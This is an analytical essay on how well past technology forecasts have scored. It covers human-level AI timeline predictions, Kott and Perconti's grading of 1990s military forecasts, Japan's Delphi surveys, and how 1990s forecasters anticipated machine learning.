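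Their published data did not record who was an expert, but it did record how each person had arrived at a prediction. One category, "expert authority", contained exactly 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper. But this category seems to have included both experts who gave a date without reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, and to have excluded experts who used a model or an argument. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others.

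Grace saw only about ten obviously dubious labels among the 95, so the labels were related to expertise. She still thought the comparison was too muddled to reveal much about experts. Sorting people by field gives different results. AI Impacts separated researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work directly towards human-level AI, from other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong then calculated new percentages for Grace's post. The median dates in the table come from statements made since 2000, while the percentages also include earlier ones.

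| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups look quite different, although the samples are tiny. Compared with AI researchers, AGI researchers gave earlier dates, and people outside both AI and futurism gave much later ones. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". The preference is weak among ordinary AI researchers, since about a quarter of them chose that range and almost as many chose dates more than 75 years away.

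This removes one argument that the experts were no better than laypeople, but it does not show that they were better or that they were right.

### Old predictions and new ones

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead these failed predictions had placed it and found an "uncanny similarity" to the other predictions. They thought recent predictors were likely making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

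But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that old predictions have not necessarily failed. A 1970 prediction about 2050 could not have failed by 2012. In his post, though, Armstrong found no prediction from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead. Many early sceptics are missing from his graph because they said AI was impossible, which gave him no date to plot. Later sceptics seem to have been a little more inclined to say "in a century or two", so they appear on it.

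AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups placed human-level AI about equally far in the future. The largest gap between the two distributions was about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. If people had been learning when AI would arrive, one might expect the predicted wait to shrink over time. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so it didn't have much time to shrink.

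All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole collection was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (½ to the sixth power). The 1972 survey of computer scientists, which covered about ten times as many people, was less optimistic.

### Who makes a prediction in public

Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and will find a publisher more easily. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several effects of this kind. People also like to share views they think others don't already hold, which favours very early and very late dates over ordinary ones.

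In places, the compilers made the problem worse by recording only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original list includes Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. In another case, people had apparently said whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two. This method produces a prediction of about 70 years whatever the group believes.

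AI Impacts tried to correct these entries, but some of the bias can't be removed. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will include it.

To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys are usually anonymous and take little effort, so people without a message to promote are more likely to take part. The survey medians ranged from 2 years earlier than comparable statements to 23 years later, and AI Impacts put the typical bias at less than a decade. The true figure may be higher, because survey answers often give the year when a person thinks AI becomes more likely than not, whereas someone making a public statement may only be agreeing that AI will exist by some later year under discussion.

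Career choice could introduce a second bias, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into the field, and the most hopeful may go into AGI. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts noted that AGI researchers' median predicted date is around two decades earlier than other AI researchers', which is in turn several decades earlier than everyone else's. AGI and other AI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, so AI Impacts expected the collection as a whole to be too early by "roughly decades".

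This second estimate is less certain because the gap between 2033 and 2051 doesn't show which group is biased. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they are optimists, or because they know something other people don't. AI Impacts admits that the second explanation is hard to rule out and treats the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias.

### Three groups and a long silence

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned list came from three groups, so even that list contains fewer than 65 independent opinions. Five were from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, or kept in touch with people who did. The blogger Alexander Kruel collected 23 more in interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser counts 29 remaining forecasts, but this is probably a slip for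 19, since the three groups add up to 46, or 71% of 65, and another 29 would make 75.

Kruel's interviewees were a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but they all answered more or less the same questions within two years. The futurists had been talking to one another for a long time. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the institute that commissioned the search and created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Because of connections like these, Muehlhauser suspected that the searchers had looked mostly within their own circles, and in his own reading he found several forecasts that should have been on the list.

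Only three of the collected forecasts date from 1971 to 1992, far too few to show what researchers expected over those 22 years. This makes it hard to support the claim that AI has been 20 years away since the 1950s.

Researchers' wariness after the early failures could explain the gap, as could a search that missed some predictions. Either way, the lack of dated predictions doesn't show that researchers thought AI was far off. People still had opinions about the date during the gap, even though few published them. In the 1972 survey, which falls in that period, about a quarter of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years.

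### Disagreement and accuracy

A collection of predictions that haven't come due can show that many of them must be wrong. If one person says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them will be off by 25 years or more. For a larger group, the average error can't be smaller than the average distance from the group's own median. With *dᵢ* for the predicted dates, *m* for their median and *T* for the year AI actually arrives:

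(1/n) × Σ |dᵢ − T| ≥ (1/n) × Σ |dᵢ − m|

Suppose three people predict that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2080, respectively. Their average error will be about 17 years if it arrives in 2040, the median prediction, and larger if it arrives in any other year. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions were often fifty years apart, so some must be far off no matter when human-level AI arrives.

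The inequality gives only a minimum error, though. Three people who all predict 2040 have a minimum error of zero but could still be wrong by a century. As AI Impacts points out, wide disagreement also doesn't show that the median is inaccurate. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the median of Armstrong's dates will be very accurate, even though many of the individual predictions were decades off.

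Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of human-level AI, so two people could give different years and both be right. Kruel asked his interviewees about machines "roughly as good as humans". The AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, perhaps with different abilities. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine that could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do.

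The 15 failed predictions are no better as a measure of accuracy. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date was wrong, and counting them adds no information. Only people who had said it would not arrive by a given date could have been proved right by 2012, and the compilers sometimes left such statements out.

Narrower predictions with nearby dates are much easier to grade. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the writer jessicata checked a prediction that an AI system would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The highest score was 37.2%, so the prediction was false.

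## How long-range technology forecasts, including those of the 1990s, scored

It is too early to say which predictions of human-level AI were right, but many forecasts about other technologies have passed their target dates. Their published scores vary widely. The 1990s forecasts of military technology that Kott and Perconti assessed scored 76%, while Fye and colleagues found a success rate of only 14% for technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead. Much of this difference comes from what each study counted as a success, so the military forecasters were probably not five times as accurate as the others.

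### Warfare in 2020

After the Soviet Union collapsed, several writers tried to predict what war would look like in 2020. Kott and Perconti, both senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, searched for such works from 1990 to 2000 and settled on five sources: a novel by an Army intelligence officer, an article in *US News & World Report*, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and papers from an Army project on future warfare. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 statements and the novel 12. After merging overlapping statements, Kott and Perconti had 81 in total.

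Kott and Perconti skipped works that gave no dates for their predictions, including a 1992 assessment they considered prescient, and works too general to grade. They also left out purely naval and air technology, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything too secret to check in public sources. The score therefore applies to specific, dated statements, mostly about land warfare. O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length, but Kott and Perconti dropped all caveats. Partly for that reason, they declined to compare the five forecasters with one another.

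A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, a company was selling the technology, or someone was using it, even experimentally. Armies did not need to have bought it in large numbers or used it in a war. Kott and Perconti reasoned that wars and politics determine which weapons an army fields, and they wanted to test forecasts of technology alone. That aim is sensible, but the rule is generous because one experimental system in one country is enough.

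The ten assessors were senior civilian Army scientists with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each worked alone and could skip statements outside their field, so the 81 statements received between four and ten grades each, for a total of 637. Where the grades differed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence. This gave them some discretion, but it can't have mattered much for most statements, because 71 of the 81 final grades were exactly 0 or 1.

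Wording seems to have caused some of the remaining trouble. One statement was that "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", meaning rotors that swivel so an aircraft can take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. The US Marines had been flying a tilt-rotor aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, for over a decade. But of the seven assessors whose grades appear in the paper, six gave the statement half a mark and one gave it zero, presumably because the Osprey mainly carries troops and cargo.

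The average grade was 0.76. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. In the paper's data, seven statements received exactly half a mark. If those count as failures, 59 of the 81 statements were right, or 73%. Up to three of the 59 may have been only mostly true, so between 69% and 73% of the statements came entirely true.

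The difficulty of the statements matters more than these few percentage points. One forecast was that "multispectral sensors will be available", but satellites had carried them since the 1970s. Another was that a boring machine would produce underground facilities, but such machines had already dug the Channel Tunnel by the time O'Hanlon's book came out. The original passages may have been more demanding, since Kott and Perconti shortened them. Still, the study has no baseline, such as the score of a person who assumed that every technology discussed in the 1990s would exist by 2020. Only a handful of the statements say that something will not exist, so that person might have done about as well as the experts.

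Even the correct forecasts leave out much of what a military planner would want to know. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, points out that the study tested qualitative capabilities, not performance figures. For example, the forecast that some tank munitions will be laser-guided counts as correct regardless of their range or how much armour they can penetrate.

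### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has a much larger archive of forecasts. Since 1971 it has run a Delphi survey about every five years, asking experts when scientific and technological developments will happen over the following 30 years. The middle answer becomes the forecast. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes a review of the first five surveys, which covered 4,320 topics in total. Yokoo works at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth.

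Twelve expert panels carried out the review in 2009, classing each topic as fully, partly or not realised. They found about 70% at least partly realised. They did not compare forecast and actual dates, because the actual date was often hard to determine, so a topic could be realised decades late and still count as a success. The 1971 survey, for example, included a forecast of a worldwide real-time network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. Yokoo includes it among the successes without saying when it came into use.

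Experts kept pushing back the expected dates for some topics. In 1977 they expected practical techniques for stopping cancer from spreading by 1993. By 1992 the expected date was 2007 or 2011, depending on which field's experts answered, and in the ninth survey it was 2023 for developing a drug and 2032 for its general use. The expected date for a system to manage city traffic slipped from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. Because the surveys repeat such topics, one persistent misjudgement can count as several failures in the total.

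The 70% also depends heavily on partial successes. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation, gives each survey's results about 20 years after it took place. The table's last column shows the share of topics that the Institute classed as short-term forecasts.

| Survey | Year of review | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Short-term topics |
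|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The fifth survey dates from the early 1990s. By 2009, nearly 20 years later, 68% of its topics had been at least partly realised and 10% fully realised. Counting each partly realised topic as half a success, an approach similar to the military study's, gives a success rate of 39%. However, the survey looked ahead to 2020, so many of its topics were not yet due in 2009.

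The share of topics fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%, but the experts didn't necessarily get worse. The fifth survey had almost no short-term topics, which are generally easier. The Institute also found that later surveys asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use. Such topics depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so panels often settled for "partly realised". The second survey had more short-term topics than the first, so a shortage of them can't explain the drop between those two, but the share of topics about widespread use rose from 19% to 25%. The panels may also have become stricter over the two decades of reviews.

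"Partly realised" could mean that one element of a topic had come true, or that the topic was true on some readings but not others, which allowed surprisingly lenient verdicts. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that came true more than five years early, and the panels had classed all 13 as only partly realised. One was that people would help balance the Earth's heat budget by using natural energy and releasing less heat. It was forecast for 2016, and the panel judged it partly realised by the end of 2009. Another was AI that imitates the brain's thought processes.

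### A second look at the 1990s topics

NISTEP later commissioned a review of the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The seventh came out in 2001, although all three supposedly date from the 1990s. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), the review covered 1,596 topics and again found about 70% at least partly realised. NISTEP then published Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023), a report on how past topics had fared after 20 years.

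The new 70% combines topics from three surveys. Of the 1,596 topics, 1,065 came from the seventh survey and 384 appeared only in the sixth. The other 147 came from the fifth, and the reviewers chose them because the 2009 panels had found them unrealised. Leaving out the fifth survey's successes could only lower the combined rate. The selection makes a modest difference, since the rate for the other two surveys alone would be about 77% if none of the 147 had come true since 2009, and about 67% if all of them had.

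The reviewers also merged topics across surveys. Where the seventh survey had repeated a topic from the sixth with a higher target, or had moved it from development to practical use, they graded the later version, which made the test harder. The way they gathered evidence may have made it easier. They first searched press releases and news reports, then sent an online questionnaire to a network of experts about topics they couldn't settle, mainly those that looked unrealised or unclear. A wrong "no" was therefore more likely to be rechecked than a wrong "yes", although specialists checked verdicts of both kinds at the end.

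### A deadline or a date

Fye and colleagues tested forecasts that each gave a year for an event. A forecast passed if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, the same tolerance Mullins used. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

Unlike the military study's rule, Fye and colleagues' rule counts a forecast as correct if the technology arrives a little late, but as wrong if it arrives much too early. If someone predicted in 2000 that a technology would exist in 2020, it would have to arrive between 2014 and 2026. The forecast would fail if the technology arrived in 2010 and succeed if it arrived in 2024, while the military study's rule would give the opposite result in each case.

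Cloning arrived earlier than forecast. Experts in Japan's sixth survey expected the cloning of livestock from body cells to be in practical use in 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The forecast looks correct if 2015 is treated as a deadline. If practical use had to come within about five years of 2015, the forecast fails unless practical use came much later than Dolly. Arguably it did, since cloning one sheep is not the same as using cloning in the livestock industry. Yokoo blames the Delphi method, because a survey that reports the middle answer hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

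Brandes (2009) checked the dates that experts had estimated in the British government's Delphi survey of the 1990s and found that most were too early. A review like Japan's, which doesn't count lateness as an error, could still have rated many of the same forecasts as successes.

A rough calculation shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast 100 technologies for 2020, and 76 of them arrived by then, at an even rate over the 25 years. Fye and colleagues' rule allows 7.5 years either way, so it would count only technologies that arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. That includes about 23 of the 76, plus however many of the other 24 arrive by mid-2027. The score would drop from 76% to somewhere between 23% and 47%, even though the technologies and their arrival dates were the same. On these assumptions, the scoring rule would account for between about half and five-sixths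 of the gap between 76% and 14%. Real technologies don't arrive at an even rate, so the proportion could be higher or lower.

The rest of the gap could come from differences in the forecasts. The two samples covered different technologies, and Kott and Perconti's statements were about whether something would exist, which is easier to satisfy than predictions of some kinds of event. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers because they were so rare, so their 14% is for forecasts of 11 to 20 years. Kott and Perconti's ran for 20 to 30 years. Longer forecasts would normally be expected to do worse, so the scoring rule is a more likely explanation.

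Forecasts of dates can be more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 paper by William Halal on TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts were off by an average of three years in one direction and one year in the other. A numerical threshold is much clearer than "available", although experts apparently judged whether a technology had reached it.

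Kott and Perconti also compare their result with two other studies of very long-range forecasts. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981, nine that forecasters had expected to happen within 30 years and nine that they had not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts (72%) were right. That is close to Kott and Perconti's 76%, but coin tosses would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the sample is too small to show much. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts from 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were.

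| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 20–30 | Exists anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Japan's fifth survey (Institute for Future Engineering) | Up to about 30 | Realised by 2009, whatever the forecast year | 10% fully, 58% partly |
| Technology in general (Fye and colleagues) | 11–20 | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
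| Mental health care (Parente and Anderson-Parente) | 30 | Happened, or failed to happen, as forecast | 72% |
| Technology in 2000 (Albright) | 33 | Judged correct for 2000 | About 80% in computing and communication, under 50% elsewhere |

Which kind of rule is better depends on the purpose. Most of the military writers were describing the world of 2020, so a weapon that appeared in 2008 doesn't contradict them. But someone deciding when to start buying a technology, or when to pass a law about it, needs to know when it will arrive. For that person the 14% is more relevant, and knowing how many forecasts came true by a deadline may be of little help.

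### Why forecasts about computing did better

Albright's divide between computing and other fields also appears in the 1990s forecasts. Kott and Perconti separated the forecast statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information from those about physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. The 38 information statements had an average score of 0.87, and the 43 physical ones 0.65. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, followed by cyber and electronic warfare at 0.94 and command and control at 0.81. Weapons for targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

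Kott and Perconti calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if half-true statements count as correct, and about 3.5% of the time if they don't. Both figures assume that the statements are independent, but many are not, so the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest.

The low score for direct-fire weapons also has a simpler cause. The category has only nine statements, and four of them form two contradictory pairs. O'Hanlon said laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two other sources expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft. In the novel, a gunship carries an electromagnetic gun, but O'Hanlon ruled such guns out. At most one statement in each pair can be entirely true, so the category could hardly have scored above seven out of nine, or 0.78. Without these four statements, the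 average for all physical technologies would be between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

Japan's review found a similar pattern, though it used different categories. Information and communication technology had a high rate of full realisation, while transport and energy had low rates even when partial successes were counted. Medicine, life science and the environment did well only when partial successes were included. Yokoo adds that technologies experts considered unimportant generally had low realisation rates, though some information technologies were exceptions. The three studies come from two countries and cover forecasts from 1967 to 2000, so computing's better record is unlikely to be due to the choice of forecasts in one study.

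Albright's explanation was that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are "far from obvious", and later work by Kott gives a reason to doubt that steady improvement alone makes forecasts accurate. He compared direct-fire weapons, from the longbow to the modern tank, by the energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and weight. This measure has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. The trend is fairly regular, yet direct-fire weapons had the worst forecasts of any category.

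The speed of improvement may matter more. A weapon whose performance doubles every 15 years improves about threefold between 1995 and 2020, while a doubling every two years, the usual figure for computer chips, gives a nearly 6,000-fold improvement. At that faster rate, a forecaster who underestimates the computing power a new capability needs by a factor of 30 will be only about ten years out. A similar error about guns would take more than 70 years to correct. Fast progress therefore keeps many forecasts from missing a distant deadline, but it doesn't make their dates precise.

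Progress in computing also made some forecasts obsolete. In communications, another technology took over in about 30% of the unrealised topics from Japan's fourth and fifth surveys, according to the Japanese original of the review, Yokoo's *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010). The fifth survey expected that by 2004 an international network based on ISDN, a standard for sending data over digital telephone lines, would cover almost every country. The review panels marked this as unrealised because an alternative had arrived, presumably the internet. The wording of a solar power forecast was similarly specific. The 1992 survey called for large amorphous silicon panels with an efficiency above 20%, which still didn't exist in 2009. The ninth survey kept the efficiency target but no longer named the material.

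The first five surveys all described services that people now use over the internet, such as booking travel, ordering goods and searching distant libraries, but none of them used the word "internet". The experts' record on AI is a separate question, because AI was a tiny part of what they graded. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) found the term in 14 survey topics in 1992, 10 in 1997 and 5 in 2001.

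## What 1990s forecasts said about AI and what they left out

Only 14 of the 1,149 topics in Japan's 1992 survey used the term "artificial intelligence", but many more dealt with intelligent machines under other names. Several forecasts from the early 1990s also mention neural networks, so it is too strong to say that forecasters of the decade overlooked machine learning. They foresaw many of the things that trained programs now do, but they seem to have missed that one approach, training a program on data, would achieve most of them.

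### Japan's 1992 survey

The most detailed of these forecasts is NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992). Thirteen working groups of specialists drew up topics in 16 fields, and 2,385 experts answered both rounds of questions in 1991.

When NISTEP grouped some of the topics by theme, it counted 225 about giving machines and systems additional "intellectual functions", up from 102 in the previous survey. Their share of all topics rose from a tenth to about a fifth in five years. The theme is much broader than AI in the usual sense, since it covers robots, intelligent vehicles, virtual reality and AI-based simulations of ecosystems. Still, NISTEP took the increase as a sign of where advanced technology was heading, which suggests that forecasters were still interested in machine intelligence.

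The table gives the experts' median dates for eight topics related to AI. Some dates come from the full report and some from NISTEP's shorter summary, *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*.

| Expected year | Development |
|---|---|
| 2000 | AI and virtual reality make architectural design simpler and more sophisticated |
| 2001 | Intelligent robots and large machines make construction work much safer and more efficient |
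| 2003 | Scientists can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence |
| 2003 | Nursing robots that can bathe people are in practical use |
| 2008 | A telephone interprets automatically between English and Japanese in real time |
| 2010 | Scientists explain human memory, recognition and learning, and model them for use in computers |
| 2017 | Engineers develop an artificial brain with around 10,000 cells, based on how the brain's nerve cells connect |
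| 2020 | Scientists explain how the brain reasons logically |

On the protein topic, the experts correctly predicted a capability but got the date wrong by 17 years. In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from proteins whose shapes scientists already knew. The topic did not include a method, so the forecast can't be judged on that.

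The forecast for the interpreting telephone is harder to judge because NISTEP defined "development" as reaching a technical goal, such as completing a first prototype. A fairly crude device could therefore satisfy the forecast. The Japanese phone company NTT Docomo launched a service of this kind in 2012, four years after the forecast date.

The survey's topic dated 2010 does include learning, but as a human ability that scientists would have to explain before engineers could copy it. The artificial brain forecast for 2017 depended on neuroscience in the same way, an assumption Claude Shannon had also made in 1963. Engineers did not need to wait for a breakthrough in neuroscience. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 650,000 units, some 65 times as many as the forecast artificial brain, and its designers had no wiring diagram of a real brain to work from. Judged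 strictly, the 2017 forecast was still wrong, because it called for a design based on the brain's connections.

The survey forecast that by 2003 ambulances and hospitals would exchange "knowledge bases" (the stores of facts and rules that expert systems use). But its more ambitious topics relied on neuroscience. In its chapter on information and electronics, NISTEP wrote that it was important to understand intellectual behaviour and develop software from the results, and that this would take a few decades. The chapter does not mention the alternative of training software on examples without understanding how people do the task.

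Respondents also rated how important it was to promote research on each topic. Of the 43 topics with the highest ratings, 35 were about health, the environment or disaster prevention, so at most eight could have been about AI. NISTEP asked people to judge importance by the situation in Japan, so the ratings are not quite predictions about which technologies would change the world most. Someone could expect a great deal from AI while believing that Japan needed earthquake research more.

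The dates are also less certain than they seem. NISTEP left out anyone who answered "don't know", so the date for the artificial brain reflects only people who named a period or said it would not happen by 2020. Only 151 people completed the second questionnaire on information and electronics. NISTEP warned that some of the more distant dates in that field might change, because nobody had yet worked out the basic principles.

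### The German survey and the next Japanese one

Germany soon put the same questions to its own experts, and Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara report that the two countries' forecast dates differed little. This suggests that the Japanese experts' expectations were not peculiar to Japan. But the comparison is little help in finding omissions, because the Germans were answering a list of topics written in Japan, and anything the working groups left out would be missing from both surveys.

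*Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) compared the answers of Japanese and German experts. Of the 106 topics in information and electronics, more were on microelectronics and optoelectronics (39) than on software (27). The paper also reported how certain the experts were of their dates, using an index where 50 would mean that equal numbers had high and low certainty. The average across all fields was about 37 in Japan and 38 in Germany.

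NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), which looked ahead to 2025, covered 14 fields, none of them devoted to AI. Within the information field, NISTEP grouped the noteworthy developments under six headings. Three covered computers, networks, and software and algorithms, and the other three covered uses such as medical care, work and education. Brain functions had a heading under life science. A reader looking for machine learning would have had to search several chapters with little help from the headings.

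### Forecasts outside the Delphi surveys

Some other forecasters did name neural networks. In 1991 Japan's Economic Planning Agency published a forecast of 110 technologies, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *U.S. Described as Ahead in Key Technologies* (1991). One was the neurocomputer, a machine designed to work like a neural network. The agency's panel rated Japan twice as competitive as the United States in this area. The newspaper said that many American scientists would disagree and that large Japanese companies had helped write the report.

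The panel expected other technologies to make the most money. It estimated that 17 of the technologies would each bring in more than $7 billion a year in Japan, and 13 of those were in electronics. Memory devices, high-definition television and optical communication had estimates of $22 billion or more. The forecast treated memory devices and optical communication as products in their own right, but both became very important to AI because training a large neural network takes huge amounts of memory and very fast links between chips.

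The *Fiscal 1992 survey report* (1993) from NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds industrial research, also lists neural networks as a promising research field. The other fields on its list include genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, as well as artificial life, intelligent materials, intelligent robots, quantum devices and "4-dimensional" devices. NEDO deserves some credit for including neural networks, but not much, because at least one field on such a long list was likely to succeed.

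In 1994 Carver Mead, a physicist and engineer who had helped make it possible to put very large numbers of components on one chip, told *Wired* magazine that neural networks "learn from experience rather than from being preprogrammed". He thought they were more flexible than standard computing and could learn from their mistakes. He also said that they had an entrenched rival and would not take over the world in five years. He was right about that, but he did not say when they would.

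Mead's remarks survive in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of predictions from 1990 to 1995 that Elon University compiled to record what people expected of the internet. The database lists them under "Getting, Sharing Information", subtopic "General", so someone searching by topic could easily conclude that nobody had predicted anything about neural networks. Even a real lack of AI predictions in the database would be weak evidence about what people thought of AI, because the collection is about the internet.

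At least five of the 81 military statements that Kott and Perconti graded require a machine to find or recognise a target by itself. One describes a gun that acquires a target and fires automatically, and another describes an unmanned sensor that processes its own data and recognises targets. A statement from the *US News & World Report* article describes processing "massive warehouses of information" and assembling it into one mosaic. People now use machine learning for tasks like these. But the statements describe what weapons and computers would do, and hardly mention how anyone would program them.

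The omission may be partly due to how Kott and Perconti shortened their material, since they could easily have cut an explanation of method that was in the original. Other officers were thinking about AI. Van Joolen (2000) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020?* for the US Army War College, with the same target year.

| Forecast | Form in which AI appears | Learning from data | Importance | Date |
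|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Planning Agency, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991) | Neurocomputers | Implied by the technology | Not among the three largest markets the newspaper named | Not reported |
| NISTEP's fifth survey (1992) | Robots, design tools, interpreting telephone, artificial brain | Human learning, to be explained and then copied | At most 8 of the top 43 topics | 2000 to 2017 |
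| NEDO (1993) | Neural networks, genetic algorithms, intelligent robots | Yes | One of many promising fields | None |
| Mead, in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database (1994) | Neural networks | Yes, as their main advantage | A rival to standard computing | Not dominant within five years |
| NISTEP's sixth survey (1997) | Ten topics that use the term AI | No heading of its own | No field of its own | Up to 2025 |
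| Military statements graded by Kott and Perconti (1991–2000) | Weapons and sensors that recognise targets | Method mostly left open | Not ranked | 2020 |

The claim that 1990s forecasters missed machine learning fits some of these forecasts much better than others. The military statements say little about method. The Economic Planning Agency's panel knew about neural networks but apparently expected more from television. The experts in the 1992 survey expected an artificial brain at about the right time but thought it would come out of neuroscience. They also expected protein prediction far too early. Mead had the right method and was right that it would take longer than five years.

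As far as these documents show, none of the forecasters predicted how general the method would be. The 1992 survey put interpreting a phone call and predicting the shape of a protein in separate fields, with separate experts and forecast dates. Much the same kind of program now does both, which would have been a remarkable forecast in 1992.

### What learned programs could already do

By the middle of the decade there was plenty of evidence that machine learning worked. In the late 1980s ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer a van from a few minutes of a person's driving. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself hundreds of thousands of times, and played nearly as well as the best humans. Speech recognition researchers had largely replaced hand-written rules with statistical models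 fitted to recordings, and by 1997 people could buy a program that took dictation at a normal speaking pace. Banks started using a neural network from AT&T to read the handwritten amounts on cheques, and by 1998 it was reading several million a day.

Each of these systems did one job that its builders had chosen carefully, so a forecaster could reasonably have seen them as a handful of useful gadgets. The decade's most famous AI success also suggested a different approach. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them with chess knowledge that people had built in.

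Many of the neural networks learned by backpropagation. The program compares the network's answer with the correct one and works out how much each connection contributed to the error, starting with the last layer and moving back towards the first. It then changes every connection slightly and repeats this over many examples. Researchers had invented versions of this method several times since the late 1960s, but a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it. The article *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits that paper with a new wave of enthusiasm for neural networks.

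In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on the method. Adding layers should in principle let a network build complicated features out of simple ones, such as a face out of edges and curves, but people could rarely get networks with several hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) to do anything impressive outside toy examples. The main exception was the convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Psychologists kept using backpropagation to model the mind, and companies used it for tasks such as detecting credit card fraud.

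Researchers were switching to the support vector machine, another way of learning from examples. It classifies a new case by comparing it with cases from its training data and weighting the similarities. It sets the weights by finding the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. Hinton concedes that these machines worked well, took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. In his view, their weakness is that they have only one layer of adjustable weights, so they can't learn features built from other features.

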